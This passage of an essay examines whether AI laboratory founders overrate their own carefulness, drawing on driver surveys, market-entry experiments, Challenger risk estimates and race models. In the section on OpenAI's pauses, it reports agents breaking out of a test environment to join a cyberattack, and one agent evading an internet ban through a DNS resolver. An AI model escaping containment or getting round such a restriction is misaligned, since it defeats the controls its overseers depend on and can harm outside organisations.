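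The same thing could happen with laboratories. People who already trust their own care are more likely to found one, so founders could have this trust even if founding a laboratory doesn't create it. Clark and Wohl object that Langer saw choice as only one of several things that make chance feel like skill, along with involvement, competition and familiarity. Founders experience all of these, so the new experiments don't rule out an illusion of control among them.

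### Drivers and passengers

The best-known evidence of overplacement is Ola Svenson's 1981 survey of 161 American and Swedish drivers, who ranked their safety or skill against other people in the study. Among the Americans, 88% thought they were safer than the median driver and 93% thought they were more skilled. Among the Swedes, the figures were 77% and 69%. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the survey with 1,203 American drivers. Of those who gave a percentile for their safety, more than 90% put themselves above the median, and about half put themselves in the safest 30%.

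A minority of drivers have most of the accidents, so most drivers can be safer than the mean. Elvik calculates in *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* that 70% to 90% of drivers are in some data sets. This doesn't show that Svenson's drivers were right, because they were ranking themselves, and only half of any group can be in its top half.

A better defence of drivers who rate themselves above average is that they were judging from limited evidence. Suppose half of all drivers are good and never crash, while each of the others has a 40% chance of crashing in the first few years. After those years, 80% of drivers have a clean record, and each of them has a 62.5% chance of being a good driver. So four-fifths of drivers could reasonably say they were probably in the better half. AI founders can't use this defence, because no laboratory has yet caused a catastrophe,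 so a clean record doesn't give any founder a reason to rank themselves above the rest.

Some apparent overplacement reflects a wish for control. Experimenters often measure confidence by offering two bets on the same prize, one that pays if the person scores in the top half and one that pays with a known probability. Someone who prefers the first bet to a 60% chance may think they have a better than 60% chance of being in the top half, or may just want the prize to depend on their own performance. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports an experiment designed to separate the two. Participants overstated their beliefs about themselves by 18% because they wanted control, and this explained at least 68% of what would usually pass for overconfidence. An earlier version put the share at 27%, so its size is uncertain. A founder who wanted control could look overconfident to an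 outsider even if he knew that a rival was just as careful as he was.

In 1993 Frank McKenna tested whether drivers' confidence was part of a general belief that bad things happen to other people. Somebody with that belief should expect to escape accidents whether or not they are driving. McKenna asked people to compare their own chance of an accident with the average person's, first as a driver and then as a passenger. They thought they were safer than average as drivers but not as passengers. He concluded that they had an illusion of control rather than general optimism. Doğan (2006), in *Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relation to Risk-Taking Behaviors*, made a similar comparison with 307 Turkish drivers and also found an illusion of control.

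McKenna's result may explain how someone can be frightened of AI and still build it. A founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–25% is not a general optimist, but he may feel much safer building AI himself, as a nervous passenger does when he takes the wheel. Elon Musk has sounded most alarmed about AI when Google or OpenAI was ahead, which fits this pattern. This feeling is partly reasonable, since drivers do have more control than passengers. But unlike a passenger who takes over the driving, a founder adds a new lab without replacing the existing ones.

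### When people underrate themselves

People can underestimate their control as well as overestimate it. In *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) had participants click a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and varied how often clicking worked. According to Collins's summary in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, participants overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time, and judged it correctly only when clicking always worked.

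Gino and colleagues explain this as ordinary error. People who are unsure how much control they have will guess closer to the middle, which is too high if they have almost none and too low if they have a lot. Langer studied lotteries, where people have no control, so participants could only overestimate it.

Journals have retracted several of Francesca Gino's other papers over concerns about their data, though she denies wrongdoing. Many Co-Authors, a project that collects her collaborators' accounts of who handled the data for each study, has a page on this paper. Being listed there isn't evidence against the paper, but its result needs support from other researchers' work.

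If the result holds, founders might underestimate the considerable control they have over whom they hire and when they release a model, and overestimate the much weaker control they have over what a very capable model will do or how their rivals will react.

Overplacement also depends on how hard the task is. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish it from overestimation, which means thinking one's own performance is better than it is. They found that on hard tasks, people usually overestimate their own performance but think others did better. On easy tasks, people usually underestimate their own performance but think others did worse.

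This can happen because people know more about themselves than about others. Suppose everybody expects to score 5 out of 10 on a test, but it turns out to be easy and the average score is 8. A typical person may realise they did well and guess 7 for themselves. They know less about everyone else, so they guess 6 for the average. They underestimate their own score but still rank themselves too high. If the test is hard and the average is 2, they may guess 3 for themselves and 4 for the others.

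Being more careful than rivals could feel easy or hard. Most people find it easy to mean well, take warnings seriously and run some tests before a release. A founder who sees care this way will probably overplace himself, especially if he can see his own laboratory's precautions but not his rivals'. Making a superintelligence safe, however, is extremely hard. For such tasks, the theory predicts that people will overestimate their own performance but not necessarily expect to do better than others. Greg Brockman's 2018 forecast that OpenAI would soon solve safety was such an overestimate, though he also ranked OpenAI above everyone else.

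I suspect that founders compare themselves with their rivals on everyday care, where the comparison is flattering, and then treat the result as if it applied to controlling a superintelligence.

### Games about entering a market

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo modeled market entry as a game in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, players decided separately whether to enter a market with a limited number of profitable places. The entrants who ranked high enough to get those places shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With four places and nine entrants, the five losers would lose $50 in total, canceling out the winners' gains. With any more entrants, the group would lose money overall.

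Chance decided the players' ranking in some rounds, and their scores in a quiz decided it in others. More people entered when skill mattered, and total profits fell. When recruiting for some sessions, Camerer and Lovallo told people that they would earn more if they were good at trivia. Excess entry was greatest in these sessions. The volunteers knew that everyone else had also volunteered for a contest of skill, but they didn't allow enough for how good that would make the competition.

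The founders of careful AI laboratories could make the same mistake. A founder may be far more worried about catastrophe than the average engineer, but he is competing with other founders, some of whom also started laboratories because they thought they would be more careful than others.

Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, found that excess entry depends on how difficult the contest is. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, and asked which they wanted to compete on for a prize. Each person's chance of winning depended on how they ranked among those who chose the same quiz. About two-thirds chose the easy quiz, and doubling its prize from $45 to $90 made little difference. Those who chose the easy quiz could expect to win $2.52 on average, against $5.09 for those who chose the hard one. Most of them had correctly predicted that the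 easy quiz would be more crowded.

In a second experiment, another 160 people could also decline both contests and take a 10% chance of $15. This time 64% entered the easy contest, 21% entered the hard one and 15% stayed out. The table gives their average scores on the hard quiz, out of 10.

| Choice | People | Real score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy contest | 103 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
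| Hard contest | 33 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Neither | 24 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

People who entered the hard contest thought their scores were more than twice as high as they really were, but they judged their rank fairly well. They thought they were about 0.2 points above average, and they were actually about 0.4 points above. People who entered the easy contest thought they were 0.6 points above average, when their lead was less than 0.1.

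Cain and colleagues found that how people ranked themselves against others predicted which contest they entered, while their estimate of their own score did not. Hard markets attract fewer people, and those who enter think they are better than others and may be right. This qualifies the claim that overconfident people rush into every market. Cain and colleagues still warn that "selecting on confidence automatically selects on overconfidence", which can offset people's tendency to rank themselves too low on hard tasks.

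Asking people to think about the competition first didn't reduce entry into the easy contest. In the second experiment, half of the participants estimated everyone's scores and choices before making their own choice, and 65% of them entered the easy contest, compared with 64% of the rest. Cain and colleagues conclude that people do consider their competitors but underestimate them. If so, thinking hard about rival laboratories won't correct a founder's ranking of his own unless he also gets better information about how careful they are.

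### From students to founders

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers playing for small sums, but real entrepreneurs make some of the same mistakes. In a 1988 study by Arnold Cooper and two colleagues, 81% of nearly 3,000 entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39% thought a business like theirs had such good odds. In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma report that founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm but decided against it, and players in an entry game all based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid little attention to the strength of the competition.

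The founders of AI laboratories were unusual in that they thought about their rivals constantly. Some also knew their rivals well, which should have helped, since Cain and colleagues note that people misjudge a vague group more than specific people they know. Experience may also help, but not reliably. In an earlier study they cite, too many people kept entering easy contests through 12 rounds with full feedback. Founders get very few attempts, and they get no feedback about catastrophe until it is too late to use.

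Overconfidence may also be less common among entrants than these results suggest. Chwolka and Raith show that it can make people more likely to enter even if most entrants aren't overconfident. Suppose 10% of people are overconfident by temperament and 20% of them start companies, while only 10% of everyone else does. Then about 18% of founders will be overconfident. This reasoning applies to overconfidence as a general trait, and doesn't remove the selection effect described in the previous section, where people enter because of an error in one particular estimate.

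The biggest difference from an entry game is that an AI founder has to judge how much safer his laboratory would be than the others, as well as his chance of winning. His misjudgements can also harm everyone, whereas players in the game lose their own money. In the arithmetic of entry, his chance of winning is q, the chance that his laboratory builds the decisive system, and his safety advantage is the gap between r_o and r_s. The risk he expects to remove is the product of the two, so his errors multiply. Suppose a founder puts q at 25% and the gap at 10 percentage points, when they are really 10% and 4 points. He expects to remove 2.5 points of risk but removes only 0.4. If his entry also adds 1 point by speeding up the field, he thinks he is lowering the risk by 1.5 points while he is raising it by 0.6.

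The entry games are mostly evidence about q, and the founders' record on q doesn't suggest overconfidence. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all reached the frontier, and Musk wrongly told his co-founders in 2018 that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. But people study these three laboratories because they succeeded, and founders whose laboratories failed may have been just as confident. The driving surveys are more relevant to safety, but drivers are judging a familiar skill. The experiments therefore give a reason to expect founders to overrate how careful they are day to day compared with their rivals. They can't show by how much, or whether founders also overrate their relative ability to control a superintelligence.

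### The shuttle's managers and engineers

People who build dangerous technology for a living are more comparable to the founders of AI laboratories than students are. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated, and he wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from the working engineers and the very low ones from managers.

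NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Feynman pointed out that at that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. The fleet flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate was close to this, but the managers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about 1,500. Ron Fouchier's estimate of the risk from his flu laboratory was probably too low as well.

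Feynman suggested that the managers had either exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He also said that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and that officials took the damage as acceptable because those shuttles had returned safely. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Louis Slotin may have reasoned in a similar way about his experiments with plutonium.

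Engineers also disagreed about the risk of failure in the shuttle's main engines. Feynman reported an estimate of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, and 1 in 300 from engineers at the NASA centre responsible for them. The builder's estimate was about 30 times lower than its customer's.

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira drew on studies of business executives to describe a way of thinking that could produce such gaps. The executives thought they could reduce risk through skill and effort after making a decision, rather than seeing it mainly as odds to accept or refuse, and they distinguished this from gambling. March and Shapira thought success could strengthen the belief, because successful managers tend to credit themselves for what was partly luck.

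An executive who thinks like this could accept that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe without feeling that he is taking a 20% gamble. He would see 20% as the risk before his own work reduced it. Amodei has expressed a similar view, that the danger depends on who builds AI and how. He may be right, since some risks do respond to skill. The shuttle's managers went wrong by believing they had already reduced the risk, when their engineers could have told them otherwise.

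### Evidence from the AI laboratories

Samuel Marks of Anthropic has the impression that concern about AI generally rises with seniority at AI companies, whereas NASA's managers were less worried about the shuttle than their staff were. This counts against AI companies simply repeating NASA's pattern. But the NASA managers were estimating the danger of their own machine, while Marks was describing concern about AI as a whole. A laboratory's leader could be more frightened of AI than anyone else there and still have too much faith in the laboratory.

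Existing surveys mostly have the same limitation. The largest, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Musk's 20% and Amodei's 10–25% are higher, so these two founders don't seem to underrate the general danger. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people working on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind. He received 44 replies, too few to compare organisations reliably.

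In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues came closer to comparing insiders with outsiders. They asked 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices that laboratories might adopt, such as outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities. On average, respondents from the laboratories supported the practices slightly more than the others. So insiders don't seem to think precautions are unnecessary, though endorsing a practice in a survey is easier than delaying a product for it.

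A better survey would copy Svenson's by asking the staff of every frontier laboratory how likely a catastrophe would be if their own laboratory built the decisive system, and how likely if each of the others did. If most of them rated their own laboratory the safest, many would have to be wrong. Asking former employees and outside evaluators the same questions would help show which ones. No published survey seems to have done this.

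The AI Safety Index, an outside ranking, could serve as a partial check. For the index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a panel of independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Musk's xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies received a D or slightly worse.

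The institute isn't neutral. It organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. The panel also relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without becoming safer. Still, the ranking gives some support to Anthropic's belief that it is more careful than most of its competitors, and none to Musk's hope that xAI would be the good alternative.

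The panel separately graded the companies' plans for keeping control of AI at least as capable as humans, and no company got better than a D. As in the hard quiz, a founder could be right that his laboratory ranks near the top but badly wrong about how well it is doing. Anthropic's narrow lead in the overall grades comes from work that companies already know how to do. The graders found that no company had a good plan for the problem that first frightened the founders, which makes it hard to believe that any of them is much safer than the others.

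## Whether someone else would have built it, and whether founders will slow down

The replaceability premise contains three claims: someone else would build AGI, they would build it about as soon, and they would be less careful. A founder who gives it as a reason to enter needs all three to be true. If nobody else would build AGI, staying out avoids the danger. If others would take much longer, staying out leaves more time for safety research. And if others would be just as careful, entering only adds a competitor.

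### Would someone else have built it?

The claim that someone else would have built advanced AI is the easiest to defend. Google started its Google Brain laboratory in 2011 without involvement from any of the three founding groups, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's language models. Yann LeCun and Jeff Dean have since founded laboratories without voicing any fear of extinction.

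Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that no technology is inevitable, and lists valuable ones that people have held back out of caution or for ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone alters the genes of human embryos, even though governments haven't explicitly agreed to prevent it. China imprisoned a researcher who altered them. Grace thinks people make real choices about technology, and the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most people assume.

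Most of her examples faced a regulator or a strong taboo. AI had neither when these laboratories began. Her list is good evidence that governments and professions could have restrained AI, but weaker evidence that one founder could have done so by staying out.

### Would they have built it as soon?

Somebody did eventually develop penicillin, another of Grace's examples, but only after a long delay. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

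Something similar may have happened with chatbots, on a smaller scale. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't open it to the general public. Anthropic had trained Claude by the summer of 2022 and was holding it back. So others had built the technology by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but without ChatGPT they might have waited much longer to sell it. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek were all founded in 2023, possibly in response to ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of what would have happened without it.

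The value of a delay depends on how much people learn in the meantime. Tan assumes that after τ years of safety research, the chance that AGI is safe is

π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ is the rate of learning. If λ is 0.2, each extra year removes about 18% of the remaining risk. Take the founder from the first section, who has a 25% chance of building the decisive system and would halve its risk. Their care lowers the overall risk by an eighth. If their entry also brings AGI forward by eight months, the lost research cancels that benefit. If it brings AGI forward by a year, a 20% risk rises to about 21.4%.

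Nobody knows the real value of λ, and it probably changes over time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a common argument for speed, that alignment research needs capable models to study, so slowing AI also slows the research. Amodei made a version of this point about the models of 2023. If λ were only 0.05, the same founder could bring AGI forward by more than two and a half years before doing harm. The argument for speed supports the early founders most, and offers little support to anyone speeding up in 2026, when, by Amodei's account, safety researchers finally have models worth studying.

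### Would they have been less careful?

DeepMind's founders had no particular rival in 2010, so they were comparing themselves with imagined future developers. OpenAI's founders had a rival in DeepMind, but DeepMind's founders also feared extinction and had insisted on a safety board when they sold the company. The AI Safety Index later graded OpenAI only slightly above Google DeepMind, a small difference to justify a second laboratory. Of the three groups, Anthropic's founders knew their rival, OpenAI, best, yet the index gave both companies the same grade.

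The lower safety grades of xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies suggest that some competitors are careless. But the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic didn't name these companies as rivals when they started. The claim that someone less careful would build advanced AI anyway has become more plausible as more companies have joined the race, which the founders helped to start.

### The argument from China

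The strongest argument against slowing down is that if careful developers do so, reckless ones will win. In 2026, the reckless competitor people have in mind is usually China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the case for a national race into four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, it matters enormously who that is, and another country is racing or probably will. They accept all four for much of their argument, then question whether AGI would bring such dominance and whether the other country is bound to race.

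They represent the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is therefore better whatever the other side does, provided that neither side's choice affects the other's. But they argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If racing were certain to make China race too, holding back would have the higher expected payoff as long as the chance of China holding back in return was above two in three. These figures are only illustrative.

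Few people in Washington would put it that high. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but he then told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports his reason, which was that America was "leading China by a lot". In 2015 Altman, by contrast, argued that such a lead gave American companies room to bear some regulation. A country far ahead can slow down a little without losing its lead, but it can't stop for long unless it can check what its rival is doing.

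China is a real competitor, as Germany no longer was by the end of 1944, so the founders aren't simply carrying on after their reason has gone. But competition with China can't have been the original reason at OpenAI, because Musk brought it up only in 2017, two years after the founding.

### Why the cost of catastrophe can cancel out

Tan's model, first published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, describes what happens to people who fully accept the replaceability premise. In the first section's terms, the leader (whoever deploys first) pays the cost I and wins the prize V if the AGI is safe, which has probability π. Otherwise each player loses D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

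Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A player wants to lead whenever the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out, and the player leads if V is above I/π, however large D is. But leading is worth it in its own right only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 10 and π is 80%, the first threshold is 12.5 and the second is 12.5 + 0.25D.

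| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Prize above which leading beats following | Prize above which leading has a positive expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

With a prize of 20 and a loss of 100 from a catastrophe, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20. Both players would be better off if nobody deployed, but each prefers to go first. Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region without deterring either player.

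D cancels out because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster. That is an extreme form of the replaceability premise, and even a little doubt about it makes D matter to the decision again. In the example with a prize of 20, a player who is unsure whether the rival will deploy does better by going first only if the chance that the rival deploys is above 70%. If the loss from catastrophe is 200 instead of 100, that chance has to be above 85%, so fear does restrain people who think their own restraint might prevent the disaster.

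The pressure is greater when each player thinks the other is less safe, because the "saviour premium" from the first section then gives each another reason to go first. At least one of them must be wrong, but both become more willing to deploy. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone take the danger more seriously, could speed up the race, because the premium grows with D. An accident in a player's own laboratory should have the opposite effect, because it is evidence that the player is less safe than it thought.

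Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. One remedy would be to require a company to deposit a large sum before deployment, which it would lose if it deployed without independent safety certification. Another would be to share the prize. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 100, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize raises the threshold for going first from 12.5 to 62.5, which is the threshold a planner who counted both players' losses would choose.

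### When restraint can last

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result. Two countries each choose a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country goes fast, both pay a shared cost c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other goes fast has a chance x of winning, which is below one half. Restraint by both is stable if

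c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

so that the shared danger outweighs what a country gains by speeding up alone. Say A is 100, B is 20, x is 25% and c is 30. If both countries go at the normal pace, each expects 60. A country that breaks ranks expects only 50, so neither wants to. But if one country expects the other to go fast, it gets 30 by racing and 10 by holding back, so it races too. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Abraham and colleagues therefore put great weight on verification.

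The harm from a catastrophe matters in Abraham and colleagues' model because two careful countries can avoid one, whereas in Tan's model no single player can. Tan attributes this difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, while Tan models a race already under way. Other recent models also disagree. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation between America and China would produce the most growth, but that the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. *The Selfish Moratorium* (Roussel et al., 2026) argues that a ban on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold now.

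These models make racing weaker evidence of a person's character. People with an ordinary dislike of risk who judge their own carefulness accurately could still race if they expected their rivals to. This is a fair defence of a chief executive in 2026, but a poor one of the decision to found a laboratory, because Hassabis and Legg weren't in a race in 2010, and Altman could have carried on running Y Combinator in 2015.

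In a version of the model with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is harder to sustain if going faster also brings larger rewards before anyone reaches AGI. This is usually the case for a company that sells each new AI model, because it earns money along the way.

### What the leaders offered in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 several leaders had publicly supported slowing down, mostly on the condition that others did too. Amodei proposed coordinated pacing in September, and Musk and Legg responded favourably. In November Amodei proposed legal speed limits.

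Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman also called for a slowdown and told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Two days before that report, OpenAI's head of global affairs had asked for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He promised to work on voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support" and endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. Backing rules that would bind OpenAI is a meaningful step, though the company would much prefer rules that also bind its competitors.

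Competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law, which protects customers from companies that conspire to restrict supply. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that laboratories could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

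*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024, and argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating. That makes Amodei's request look less like a convenient excuse for not acting. Altman had a point too, because some cooperation clearly doesn't need a waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models in 2025. An agreement to stop training is legally much riskier than a joint test, so the two men may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. The subscribers' lawsuit makes Amodei's caution easier to believe, though it doesn't show that they are right about the law.

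### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI also stopped some of its work without waiting for anyone else. In July 2026 thousands of its agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

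OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring a model added about 20% to the cost of running it.

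In early September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a critical cybersecurity risk. Days later it disclosed that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked (Fortune, 2026). On 20 September, an agent being tested on a search task got around its internet ban by using a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the addresses of websites, to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, points out that this happened after the improvements OpenAI had announced in August.

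OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about security. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI said that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

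The pauses are better evidence than the speeches, because OpenAI gave something up while its rivals were free to continue. An appetite for risk and reward alone doesn't explain the pauses well. But OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations' computers, so lawsuits, angry lawmakers and nervous customers were also good reasons to stop. The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total and covered only part of the company's work. OpenAI may also have had less to lose than it seemed, since it was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some advanced training that summer.

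What happened between the pauses gives some support to the selected overconfidence explanation. OpenAI judged its new controls good enough to resume training, and less than five weeks after it announced them, an agent found a gap in them. But in September OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again, which a company that saw each failure as a one-off would not have said.

Tan's prediction about warning shots has been fairly accurate so far. The attack on Hugging Face frightened people and led OpenAI to improve its security, but none of the leading laboratories left the race. The founders have acted like people who take accidents seriously but won't give up their place unless their rivals do. They could be acting out of genuine concern, or out of ambition and a good sense of public opinion.

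### Offers that nobody can accept yet

Offering to stop if everyone else stops commits a founder to little when the others are unlikely to agree, so the offer is weak evidence of what the founder wants. Suppose 90% of founders who mainly fear catastrophe would make this offer, and 70% of founders who mainly want to win would make it too, because it sounds responsible. If the two types are equally common, a founder who makes the offer has only a 56% chance of being the fearful type. A long, expensive halt by one laboratory would be far stronger evidence. If 30% of the fearful founders and 3% of the ambitious ones would do that, a founder who did so would have a 91% chance of being the fearful type.

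The lack of such a halt isn't strong evidence of bad faith, though. On these figures, 70% of the founders who fear catastrophe wouldn't stop alone either. They might be right, because a laboratory that does so may only let somebody worse take the lead.

A written pledge could make the offers easier to judge. Each laboratory would promise to stop specified kinds of training once named rivals had signed the same promise and outside inspectors could check every signatory. The founders would have to accept or refuse specific terms, and everyone could see who hadn't signed. Trump's refusal to slow down doesn't rule this out, because companies can limit their own work without a new law, though they would probably need the antitrust waiver that Amodei asked for.
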